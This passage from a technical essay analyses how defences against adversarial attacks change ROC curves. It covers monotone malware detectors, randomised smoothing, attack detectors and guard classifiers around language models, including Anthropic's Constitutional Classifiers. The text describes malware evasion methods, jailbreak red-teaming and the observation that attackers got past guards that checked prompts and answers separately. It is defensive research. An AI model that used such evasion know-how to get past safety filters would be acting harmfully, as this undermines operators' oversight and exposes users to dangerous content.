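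| MalConv | non-negative | 0.953 | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| N-gram | ordinary | 0.996 | 98.7% | 100% |
| N-gram | non-negative | 0.955 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 | ordinary | 0.971 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Spam, 2006 | non-negative | 0.835 | 82.0% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 | ordinary | 0.997 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spam, 2007 | non-negative | 0.930 | 94.0% | 0% |

In malware detection, the restriction mainly lowered recall and barely changed precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this suits security products, for which missing some malware is usually preferable to raising false alarms. But the restriction did not reduce false alarms. Their figures imply a test set of roughly half malware and an FPR of about 8% to 9% for all four detectors, and the non-negative versions caught 8 to 10 percentage points less malware.

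No scanner could run at that FPR. Fleshman and colleagues plot the clean ROC curves of all four detectors but give recall figures at only one threshold. Under the equal-spread normal model, the n-gram model's two AUCs would mean that TPR falls from 92% to 53% at an FPR of 1%. The real curves may have a different shape, but a 0.04 drop in AUC could still involve a large loss of TPR at low FPRs.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. This would limit the loss of performance on clean data, but an attacker who avoided triggering the switch would face the ordinary model.

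In another experiment from the same year, restricting a network to non-negative weights increased false alarms but not missed malware. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, trained a network on 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. The attack added features to malicious apps one at a time. The restriction reduced evasion from 96.7% to 0%. The network missed 6.29% of malware with or without it, but its FPR rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. On a million harmless apps, that would mean 7,500 false alarms instead of 2,100.

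Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some clean performance. The best such network did worse than the strictly non-negative one on every measure, with 18.9% evasion, 11.2% of malware missed and an FPR of 1.7%.

Incer and colleagues, also in 2018, built a monotone detector for Windows programs from decision trees. Training rules out any split that would lower a file's score for having a feature. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer and colleagues regarded as a trade-off for security.

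### When adding content removes evidence

The proof applies only if the attacker cannot reduce any of the detector's features, and MalConv does not meet that condition. It reads every file at a fixed length of 2.1 million positions and pads shorter files with a special token. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat the token as weak evidence of malice. Appending a section to a file replaced some of these tokens and so removed some of that evidence.

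That explains the 0.6% of files that still evaded non-negative MalConv. Those files also evaded detection when Fleshman and colleagues filled the section with random bytes, so the attack's choice of bytes did not matter. To fix this, the researchers propose setting the token's internal representation to zero.

In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) cite three studies in which malware still evaded non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. They trace the weakness to the layer that converts each byte value into eight numbers. Those numbers have no natural order, so replacing a padding token with a real byte can lower some of them even when all the weights are non-negative.

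In their own attack, Kargarnovin and colleagues inserted code that never runs into the source code of a tool for disguising malware. The inserted code contained system calls and text typical of harmless Windows programs. They compiled 2,000 variants, of which ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% and non-negative MalConv only 0.08%. They suspect that recompiling the program destroyed the byte patterns that the network had learned to recognise. Adding source code can therefore replace bytes in the compiled program. All the variants came from one program, so the rates may be very different for other malware.

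Their alternative detector, Mal2GCN, describes a program by its functions, the calls between them, and the system calls and text strings that each function uses. With non-negative weights throughout, it detected all 2,000 variants, while the unrestricted version detected 40%. On clean data, the restriction lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4% and recall from 97.2% to 95.1%, which suggests that the choice of features strongly affects how much the restriction reduces performance on clean data.

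The guarantee does not cover new functions. Mal2GCN averages its results over all the functions in a program, so adding a function with nothing suspicious in it can lower the average, even though adding system calls or text to an existing function cannot.

### Evenly weighted models

A milder restriction limits how much the detector relies on any one feature. In work on Android malware, Demontis and colleagues capped the size of every weight in a linear detector but still allowed negative weights. If no weight exceeds K in absolute value, changing k yes-or-no features can lower the score by at most kK. A file that scores c above the threshold therefore stays flagged after any attack that changes fewer than c/K features.

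The cap makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Fleshman and colleagues report that an additive attack by someone who knew the model cut the detection rate of Demontis and colleagues' detector from 95% to 60%.

Herzog and colleagues tested the same method on newer data, with an attacker who could insert up to 100 code fragments taken from harmless apps. After these insertions, all the malware that the detector had caught evaded it. The method's cap also reduced F1 on clean data from 30.5% to 26.9%.

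### Why robust detectors are monotone

If an attack cannot lower a detector's ROC curve for any set of files, the detector must be monotone in the sense that the attacker's permitted changes never reduce a file's score. Such a detector fully resists the attack, so no permitted change can turn a flagged file into an unflagged one at any threshold. When the threshold equals a file's own score, the detector just flags that file. It must still flag the altered file, so the altered file's score must be at least as high.

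Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a related result about how such a detector works. Any robust detector is equivalent to one that converts the original features into new ones and then applies a monotone function to them. Their definition of robustness fixes one threshold, but their proof relies on the order of the scores, so it needs the stronger condition of robustness at every threshold. (With a single threshold, the argument works for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score.)

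The theorem does not show how to find useful features, because the new feature could be the robust detector's own score. It also does not imply that a monotone classifier will perform well on an existing set of features. Gimenez and colleagues tested how well monotone classifiers perform with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features of Windows programs, and with 40 features they chose because an attacker would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The table gives their results for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

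| Features | Trees | Clean AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | ordinary | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotone | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | ordinary | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotone | 0.762 | 100% |
| EMBER features that sample attacks never lowered | ordinary | 0.938 | 100% |
| EMBER features that sample attacks never lowered | monotone | 0.867 | 100% |

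On the full EMBER set, the monotone restriction lowered AUC without improving robustness, because an attacker can lower the values of many features by adding content. For example, EMBER records what share of a file each byte value makes up, and adding other bytes lowers that share.

Most of the robustness came from removing such features. Ordinary trees trained on the filtered features resisted every attack and had a much higher AUC than monotone trees. But the attacks used only the detectors' outputs and were limited to 60 seconds each, so a stronger attack might still evade the ordinary trees. Monotone trees are guaranteed to resist evasion as long as the attacker cannot lower any of the remaining features.

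Discarding every feature that an attacker can lower may lose useful information. If malware can swap one system call for an equivalent one, the attacker can lower the count of the first call but not the total for the two. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network that learns such combinations from example attacks and feeds them into monotone layers. Its AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.916 for an ordinary network, and it resisted attacks on 96% of files, compared with 82%. The protection depends on how well the example attacks represent real ones.

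### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce the performance that monotone detectors lose on unattacked data. It detects Android malware from text strings extracted from an app, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Earlier detectors usually use only a list of strings chosen during training. In the test period, a list of 10,000 covered only about 27% of a typical app's strings.

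MalSets works in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers. The encoder accepts any text, so strings that first appeared after training count too.
2. A small network reduces each list to 200 numbers. Its weights can be negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, max pooling keeps the highest value among all the app's strings.
4. A final layer multiplies the 200 values by non-negative weights and adds them up.

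The score of an app with a set of strings S is therefore

s(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ × (the maximum of φⱼ(x) over all x in S), with every wⱼ ≥ 0,

where φⱼ(x) is the jth of the 200 numbers for string x. Adding a string doesn't change the numbers for the existing strings, so each maximum either rises or stays the same, and so does the score. Only the final layer needs non-negative weights.

In a non-negative network that adds up contributions, many slightly suspicious strings can outweigh one that is clear evidence of malware. This may penalise large harmless apps, because they tend to contain more strings. Replacing the sum with max pooling avoids this build-up.

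Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from the 30 months to December 2024. The strongest attacker knew the model and repeatedly inserted whichever harmless code fragment lowered the score most. The detectors were not trained on the attacked apps in the tests that produced the F1 figures under attack below.

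| Detector | Monotone | Clean F1 | Attacked F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | yes | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| MalSets design with an unrestricted final layer | no | 48.1% | 2.3% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | no | 43.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | no | 38.1% | 0% |
| Boosted trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues | yes | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | no | 37.5% | 0% |
| Neural network with non-negative weights | yes | 13.1% | 13.1% |
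| Linear | no | 30.5% | 0% |
| Linear with non-negative weights | yes | 23.6% | 23.6% |

MalSets is clearly the best of the monotone detectors here and slightly better on clean data than the ordinary neural network it was developed from. In the comparison with that network, MalSets' better design offsets the loss from the restriction. With the same design and an unrestricted final layer, clean F1 is 48.1%, so the restriction lowers F1 by 9.7 points, or a fifth. Linear detectors lost 23% of their F1 to the same kind of restriction, boosted trees 37% and the neural network 65%, so the relative loss is smallest for MalSets.

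The improvement does not require the text encoder. A monotone detector with max pooling and a fixed list of 100,000 strings, each with its own simple code, had a clean F1 of 40.5%. But MalSets was better at assigning low confidence to its errors, which helps when analysts choose which apps to check.

More strings help because, with a short list, a harmless app can contain every listed string that a malicious app contains. A monotone detector then has to give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with every string included.

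The results don't show how the restriction changes the ROC curve. Herzog and colleagues list FPR and the false negative rate as measures, but their results tables include F1 without either rate. With 9.5% malware, an F1 of 38.4% could mean a TPR of 38% at an FPR of 6.5%, or a TPR of 25% at an FPR of 0.5%. The loss in TPR on clean data at a matched FPR could therefore be larger or smaller than the drop in F1.

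The benefit of restriction also depends on how quickly an operator can learn from an attack. Without retraining on attacked apps, the unrestricted version of MalSets had an F1 36 points below that of MalSets. When the monthly updates included attacked apps, the gap was 1.7 points, with the unrestricted version at 36.7%. If the attacker kept altering each app until analysts were also unlikely to select it for labelling, the gap was 8.1 points, with the unrestricted version at 30.3%.

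All of this assumes that attackers only add content. Renaming a component removes one string and adds another, and encrypting text can hide it from the extractor. Either change could lower a monotone detector's score. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise features, but do not test such attacks. They also warn that someone could add malicious features to harmless apps to corrupt the training data. Fleshman and colleagues argue that stopping additive attacks is still useful because it forces attackers to do harder work.

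### Randomised smoothing and deletion

Other defences guarantee protection against a limited number of changes, including replacements and removals. Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one, and uses the share classified as malicious as the score. One way to alter a program is to delete bytes at random.

To derive the guarantee for inserted bytes, suppose each copy drops each byte independently with probability p, and the classifier flags a share v of the copies of a malicious file. If an attacker inserts k bytes, a copy drops all of them with probability pᵏ. The remaining bytes then have the same distribution as a copy of the original file, so the new share of flagged copies is at least pᵏv. At a voting threshold t, the guaranteed attacked TPR is the share of malicious files for which pᵏv ≥ t.

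Guaranteeing protection against larger attacks requires dropping more of the file. For a file with v close to 1 and a voting threshold of one half, dropping 97% of the bytes in each copy protects against 22 inserted bytes. Protection against 1,000 would require dropping 99.93%, so the classifier would have only 0.07% of the file to use in each copy. Lowering the voting threshold would also extend the guarantee, but it would cause more false alarms.

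Gimenez and colleagues report that randomised smoothing significantly lowers the accuracy of Windows malware detectors, though they give no TPR or FPR on clean files. The method can protect against attacks that replace or delete a few bytes, which the proof for monotone detectors does not cover. It offers little protection against malware authors who can append as much data as they like.

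## Input filters and attack detectors

An input filter acts on inputs before they reach the classifier and does not change the classifier's weights, so an operator can add one to a running system. Some filters transform every input, for example by compressing or denoising it, to try to remove what an attacker added. Others are detectors of adversarial examples, which let most inputs through unchanged and flag those that seem altered. A transformation lowers the ROC curve on clean inputs when it discards information the classifier needs, and a detector lowers it by flagging unattacked inputs.

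### Transforming every input

Feature squeezing rounds values coarsely, for instance by reducing the number of colours in an image, or smooths each pixel with its neighbours. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a denoiser estimates the image without the added noise. These methods work if the attacker's change is finer than the detail the classifier relies on.

No input transformation g can improve on the best possible ROC curve for clean data. A classifier that applies g to x and then classifies the result is still a classifier of x, so the best classifier of x has at least as high a TPR at every FPR. Real classifiers fall short of this best curve, so a filter may improve one by removing noise that it had learned to use.

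The earlier worked model shows how much rounding can hurt a classifier. Its strong feature alone gave an AUC of 0.921 and a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%. If a filter keeps only that feature's sign, 84% of positives and 16% of negatives have a positive sign, and AUC falls to 0.841. TPR at an FPR of 1% falls to 5%, because the system can reach that FPR only by flagging a random one in 16 of the inputs with a positive sign. The filter also lowers AUC under attack. If an attacker can lower each positive's feature by 0.4, AUC is 0.784 with the filter and 0.871 without it.

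Rounding works better when clean values lie far from the rounding boundary. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each one to black or white erases even a fairly large change. Photographs also contain the shades in between, so some of their pixels will always be close to a boundary.

A classifier trained on unfiltered inputs may also handle filtered ones badly. Retraining it on filtered inputs can fix that part of the performance loss, but cannot restore information the filter removed.

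In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) warn that denoising every image can blur clean ones and lower the classifier's accuracy. Their system computes 18 statistics that follow regular patterns in natural images, and denoises only images where those patterns look disturbed. They argue that this leaves accuracy on clean images unaffected, which is true only if the detector never flags a clean image. If it flags 5% of them and denoising lowers accuracy on those by 10 points, overall clean accuracy falls by half a point. That loss is small, but any adversarial image the detector misses reaches the classifier without being denoised.

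The losses can be much larger. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) compared four defences for a McAfee neural network that classifies Windows programs by their calls to 491 system functions. The attack used a substitute network to choose which calls to add to malware. One defence used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the 491 features to 19 combinations and retrained the classifier on those. Another, a detector, flagged a program if squeezing its features changed the network's prediction too much. Defensive distillation trained a second network on the first one's output probabilities.

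| Defence | FPR on harmless programs | TPR on unaltered malware | TPR on attacked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 88.3% | 30.4% |
| PCA | 32.6% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 41.4% | 43.8% | 55.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 57.2% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| Adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.8% | 93.1% |

PCA tripled detection of attacked malware, but on a million harmless programs it would raise 326,000 false alarms instead of 36,000. The distilled network flagged harmless programs, malware and attacked malware at almost the same rate, so at this threshold it did no better than chance. Squeezing did only slightly better on unaltered programs.

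Two of the published figures are uncertain. Huang and colleagues' table lists squeezing's 43.8% as a true negative rate, the share of negatives left unflagged. They write that squeezing lowered malware detection, which suggests that the figure is a TPR in the wrong column. However, unaltered malware is a negative for a tampering detector, so the column could be right, in which case squeezing flagged 56.2% of unaltered malware as tampered with. For adversarial training, the FPR is 0.5% when calculated from the table but 0.2% in the text. Huang and colleagues also built a separate dataset for that defence, with duplicates removed, so its row may not be comparable with the others.

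Each row reports a single operating point. PCA may have shifted the scores as well as damaging the ranking, and without ROC curves it is impossible to tell how many of the extra false alarms a new threshold would remove.

### The arithmetic of a detector plus a classifier

Suppose the classifier has a false positive rate of F and a true positive rate of T at its threshold. A detector flags a share r₀ of negatives and r₁ of positives, independently of the classifier's score within each class, and every flag counts as an alarm. A negative avoids an alarm only if both components pass it, which happens with probability (1 − r₀)(1 − F). The combined system therefore has

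FPR = r₀ + (1 − r₀)F

TPR = r₁ + (1 − r₁)T.

If a classifier has F = 2% and T = 95%, and a detector flags 3% of each class when nobody is attacking, the system's FPR is 4.9% and its TPR is 95.2%. The detector raises false alarms per million harmless inputs from 20,000 to 49,400 and barely changes the TPR.

The new ROC curve runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (r₀, r₁), then follows a scaled-down copy of the old curve to (1, 1). The system cannot have an FPR below 3% unless the operator ignores some flags. Ignoring a random share of them moves the system back along the straight line, where an FPR of 1% gives a TPR of only 1%. An operator who can accept an FPR of 5% has to run the classifier itself at 2.1%, because the detector alone produces an FPR of 3%.

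AUC follows from counting pairs. If flagged inputs rank above all others and tie with each other, and A is the classifier's own AUC, then

AUC = r₁(1 − r₀) + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₀)A + r₀r₁/2.

The terms cover pairs in which only the positive is flagged, neither is flagged, and both are flagged. If 3% of positives and 3% of negatives are flagged, an AUC of 0.98 falls to 0.952.

The detector helps when r₁ rises under attack. If a disguise lowers the classifier's TPR to 10% but the detector flags 80% of the disguised positives, the system's TPR is 82%. An adaptive attacker would try to lower both the classifier's TPR and the detector's flag rate at once.

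Real detectors are rarely independent of the classifier. Without assuming independence, the FPR can be anywhere from the larger of r₀ and F to their sum, here from 3% to 5%. The detector adds the fewest false alarms when it flags negatives the classifier already flags by mistake.

### Counting the inputs that the system refuses

The arithmetic changes if flags don't count as alarms. A system may discard flagged inputs without raising an alarm, so that its records show them as negatives. Evaluators may also treat a flag as an abstention and leave the input out of the count. The same detector and classifier then give different results on clean data:

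| Treatment of flagged inputs | FPR | TPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 2.0% | 95.0% | 0.980 |
| Counted as alarms | 4.9% | 95.2% | 0.952 |
| Counted as negatives | 1.9% | 92.2% | 0.952 |
| Left out of the count | 2.0% | 95.0% | 0.980 |

Counting discarded inputs as negatives makes the FPR look slightly better than before, even though the system discards 30,000 of every million harmless inputs. It also counts discarded malware as missed, although that malware did no damage. Leaving flagged inputs out of the calculation makes the detector appear to have no drawbacks.

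If the detector tends to flag difficult inputs, excluding them can even make the clean curve look better. The seven-input example has an AUC of 0.917. If the detector flags the negative scored 0.6 and the positive scored 0.4, the system refuses to classify two of the seven inputs, but excluding them raises the AUC to 1 because the classifier ranked the other five perfectly.

*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) avoids part of this problem by using two measures. "Accuracy" is the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier gets right. "Error" is the share of attacked inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. Rejections therefore count against the system on clean inputs and in its favour on attacked ones. For a security classifier, reporting the shares of alarms, passes and refusals separately for harmless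 inputs, ordinary positives and attacked positives is clearer, because readers can then count refusals in the way that suits their own system.

### ROC inversion and repair

An operator might instead reverse the classifier's decision on every flagged input, reasoning that a successful attack has made that decision wrong. Echauz and colleagues show that under ordinary conditions this makes an optimal classifier worse, an effect they call ROC inversion.

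They used the model described earlier, in which scores run evenly from −10 to 10, the classifier is right 93% of the time, and its odds of being right at a score of s are e^|s| to 1. Their detector also uses only the score to separate the classifier's errors from its correct decisions. They tuned it for a setting in which half of the classifier's decisions are errors. Correct decisions normally outnumber errors by 13.4 to 1, so assuming equal numbers multiplies the odds of an error at every score by 13.4. An error is then more likely than a correct decision at scores between −2.597 and 2.597, where e^|s| is below 13.4.

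In ordinary conditions, 26% of inputs score in that band, and the classifier is right on 76% of them. The reversal reduces that to 24%, which lowers overall accuracy from 0.93 to 0.79. AUC falls less, from 0.98 to 0.94. The curve doesn't change below an FPR of 0.7%, because the highest scores lie outside the band.

Echauz and colleagues repeated the test on a network that separates handwritten 1s from other digits, and reversed its decisions for scores between −1.6 and 1.6. The ROC curve appeared to change little, but the false positive rate rose almost tenfold.

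The loss in accuracy depends on the error rate for which the detector is tuned. If Echauz and colleagues had tuned it for the true error rate of 6.9%, it would have flagged nothing and left accuracy unchanged. If they had tuned it for an error rate of 20%, it would have flagged scores between −1.21 and 1.21, and accuracy would have fallen to 0.90.

The loss also depends on what information the detector uses. Reversing the classifier's decisions on flagged inputs raises accuracy only if more than half of those decisions are wrong. If the classifier's error rate is 6.9%, the detector has to flag errors at more than 13.4 times the rate at which it flags correct decisions. If the error rate is 1%, it has to flag them at more than 99 times that rate. A detector that uses only the score cannot do this if the classifier already makes the best use of that score. A detector that examines the whole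 input might do it if the classifier has missed useful information there, so inversion is not inevitable for real networks.

Reversing decisions is also the harshest response to a flag. If the system in the model sent flagged inputs to an analyst instead, the analyst would have to examine 26% of inputs, and the system would be 99% accurate on the rest.

The same reversals help during a large campaign. If errors of the same kind make up half of all inputs, reversing decisions in the band raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.84. The reversals help only once errors exceed about 19% of inputs, so the operator needs to know that a campaign is under way. Echauz and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, which requires no labels. They note that attackers can avoid this check by sending only inputs that the classifier misjudges with high confidence.

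Reversals don't help in every campaign. In the model, if half of each class is misclassified but positives make up less than about 7% or more than about 93% of inputs, the most accurate rule is again a single threshold, and the defender can only move it. In security work, positives often make up less than 7% of inputs. Reversals also don't help if the attack makes difficult inputs more common without changing which class is likelier at any score. Echauz and colleagues consider such an attack unrealistic because the attacker would need to control all the inputs the classifier receives.

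### What a robust accuracy of 99% counts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that does look beyond the final score. It rests on their observation that an attack often causes an abrupt change at a few layers of a network, whereas harmless changes to an image spread more evenly. The detector combines two tests:

1. Small networks, trained only on clean images, try to reconstruct the values in earlier layers from those in the last one. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack.
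2. The system slightly transforms the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the values inside the network. A disproportionate change in the prediction suggests an attack.

Yun and colleagues use each result's distribution on clean images to convert it to a common scale, then square the converted results and add them. They then use a separate set of clean images to choose a threshold.

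The undefended classifier correctly classified 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images and none of the images attacked with PGD. With the detector set to an FPR of 5%, clean accuracy fell to 88.70%, because correct classifications don't count when the detector rejects the image. If the detector flagged exactly 5% of clean images, it rejected about 4% of those the classifier got right and 16% of those it got wrong. Flags independent of the classifier's errors would have reduced clean accuracy slightly more, to 87.9%.

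The reported robust accuracy under PGD was 99.27%, where an attacked image counts as a success if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. The classifier labelled none of these images correctly, so all of the successes were images the detector flagged. That may be enough for a service that only has to keep attacked images out, but not for a car that has to read a road sign.

The figure also assumes an attacker who ignores the detector. The table gives robust accuracy at the same FPR and a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

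| Attack | Designed to evade the detector | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 99.3% |
| AutoAttack | no | 88.9% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | yes | 33.7% |
| PGD against classifier and detector together | yes | 20.7% to 23.4% |

Orthogonal-PGD attacks one component with steps that do not undo progress against the other. For the two adaptive attacks, Yun and colleagues excluded images that the classifier had misclassified before the attack. The rows are therefore not exactly comparable, but the difference in denominators is far too small to explain the fall.

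The detector worked better in front of an adversarially trained classifier. In one test with an adaptive attack, the classifier alone labelled 55.9% of images correctly, the detector flagged 73.0%, and 83.1% were either flagged or labelled correctly, which counted as a success. If the classifier and detector had succeeded independently, that figure would have been 88.1%, so the detector flagged many attacked images that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway.

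The share of clean inputs that a detector flags can also change after deployment. Yun and colleagues' detector, with its threshold set for an FPR of 5%, flagged 35% of images with harmless random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Choosing a new threshold from images of the same kind brought the rate back to about 5%, but an operator can do this only after noticing the change and collecting suitable examples.

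Setting a threshold for a low FPR also requires many clean examples. Yun and colleagues set the threshold at a chosen rank among the scores of clean examples, which guarantees the target FPR on average if future inputs resemble those examples. For an FPR of 0.1%, this rule needs at least 999 clean images, and with fewer it flags nothing. Moitra and colleagues used 200 clean images to set their detector's threshold.

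### Why a detector's AUC says little about the system

A detector's AUC usually measures how well it separates attacked inputs from clean ones, while the system's AUC measures how well it separates positives from negatives, such as malware from harmless files. A detector can therefore have a very high AUC and still worsen the system's ROC curve. The detector in Echauz and colleagues' model has an AUC of 0.91 for telling errors from correct decisions, yet acting on its flags cut accuracy by 14 points.

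Moitra and colleagues report AUCs above 0.9 for their detector across many attacks. Under the equal-spread normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches only 30% of attacked inputs at an FPR of 1%, and 10% at 0.1%. Yun and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.9985 against a single-step attack with a budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. At a budget of 8, it caught 86.8% of attacked images at an FPR of 5% but only 57.7% at 1%.

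When attacks are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its TPR is high and its FPR is low. For example, if one image in a thousand is attacked, and a detector has a TPR of 99.27% and an FPR of 5%, only about one in fifty of the images it flags has been attacked.

A detector adds no protection, however high its AUC, if the only attacked inputs it flags are ones the classifier already classifies correctly. Evaluators therefore need the detector's and the classifier's results for each input, which two separate ROC curves do not show.

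### Combining flags and scores

Treating every flag as an alarm is rarely the best way to combine a detector with a classifier. In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007) used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive a decision rule for combining binary classifiers, and proved that no other rule has a better ROC curve. One detector and one classifier have four possible combinations of outputs. The rule divides each combination's probability among positives by its probability among negatives, and raises alarms on the combinations with the highest ratios first.

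The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the classifier's TPR falls to 10% on disguised positives and the detector flags 80% of them.

| Outcome | Negatives | Ordinary positives | Disguised positives | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 0.06% | 2.85% | 8% | 47.5 | 133 |
| Classifier only | 1.94% | 92.15% | 2% | 47.5 | 1.0 |
| Detector only | 2.94% | 0.15% | 72% | 0.05 | 24.5 |
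| Neither | 95.06% | 4.85% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A detector flag doesn't change the likelihood ratio for ordinary positives, so the best rule for catching them ignores the detector. For disguised positives, a flag alone is much stronger evidence than a classifier alarm alone.

When only some positives are disguised, classifier alarms rank above lone flags until the disguised share reaches about 67%. Below that share, an operator should ignore lone flags if the highest acceptable FPR is 2%, but include them if it is 4.9%. If a tenth of positives are disguised, including lone flags raises overall TPR from 86.5% to 93.8%.

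The attacker influences the rates in the "disguised" column, so a rule that is optimal for last month's attack may be poor for the next one.

Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010), in *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space*, report that their method of estimating combinations did significantly better than requiring both components to agree or accepting an alarm from either. The advantage was largest when training data was limited and imbalanced.

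### Detection and robust classification

If flags count as alarms, a detector and a classifier together form another classifier, which raises the same questions about robustness as any other. Florian Tramèr proved that, with unlimited computing time, allowing a system to refuse to answer at most doubles the attack budget it can withstand, although refusing seems easier than classifying correctly because the system only has to notice that something is wrong.

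Suppose a system with a detector is robust on some image at a budget of ε. This means it labels the clean image correctly without flagging it, and for every change within ε it either gives the correct label or refuses. One can then build a classifier that never refuses by searching all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the original system does not flag, and returning that image's label.

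If an attacker changes the clean image by at most ε/2, the search always finds an unflagged image, because the clean image itself is within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the attacked image and therefore within ε of the clean one. The original system labels every unflagged image in that range correctly, so the new classifier gives the correct label.

This argument can be used to check claims about detectors. If Yun and colleagues' clean accuracy of 88.70% and robust accuracy of 99.27% at a budget of 8 were worst-case figures, they would imply that there is a classifier that never refuses an input and correctly classifies at least 88% of images at a budget of 4. But the network behind the detector had no robust accuracy of its own under PGD at a budget of 8. The adaptive attacks confirmed that 99.27% was far from the worst case.

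The proof relies on searching every image within ε/2, which would take an impractical amount of time. A detector might therefore still provide protection that no classifier of similar speed could match.

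## Filters around language models

Companies that offer chatbots often put a separate classifier, or guard model, around the language model. It scores the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A moderation guard looks for harmful content, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. A prompt-injection detector looks for text meant to override the operator's instructions, which may be in a web page or document that the model reads for a user.

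For a moderation guard, the clean curve uses plainly worded harmful requests as positives, and the attacked curve uses jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past the safeguards. For a prompt injection detector, every positive is already an attack, so the clean curve uses plain injections and the attacked curve uses disguised ones.

The FPR is the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks. Operators rarely know which live requests are harmless, so they usually report the share of all traffic that the guard refuses. If a share π of requests is harmful,

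refusal rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

When harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate is approximately an upper bound on the FPR. For example, if a guard refuses 0.05% of traffic and correctly blocked requests make up 0.02%, its FPR is about 0.03%. The language model also refuses some requests by itself, so only the additional refusals should be attributed to the guard.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

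*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The researchers start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers for each kind. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and add a large pool of harmless text.

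One filter scores the prompt. A second scores the answer after each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. In one test, including examples of permitted content in the training data improved robustness by more than 40%, because the filters learned to distinguish permitted from prohibited content more precisely.

The two best-known results come from different systems.

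| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
| Test | about 4,720 hours of attempts by people | 5,681 automated attempts of kinds absent from training |
| Result | nobody found an attack that answered all ten target questions | 95% blocked, compared with 14% without the guards |
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | about 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guards |

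The prototype withstood people who were paid to break it, but it refused 44% of traffic, which is too much for any company to deploy. The later system was practical to deploy, but its 95% figure comes from automated attempts. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons that the prototype covered. That version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the attacks recorded against the prototype, although the attackers had not designed those attacks for the new version.

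The later system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, but that is only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The FPR also depends heavily on which harmless requests the evaluator chooses. Sharma and colleagues tested the later system on several kinds:

| Harmless requests | Blocked by the guards |
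|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry exam questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions | 26.05% |

The Claude.ai and WildChat rates count only the refusals that the guards added to those the model already made. A chemist could see a far higher refusal rate than the average for all traffic. Larger guards blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so these false refusals seem to occur partly because small guards interpret technical material poorly.

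### The 2026 successor

Attackers later found ways past filters that checked prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less often.

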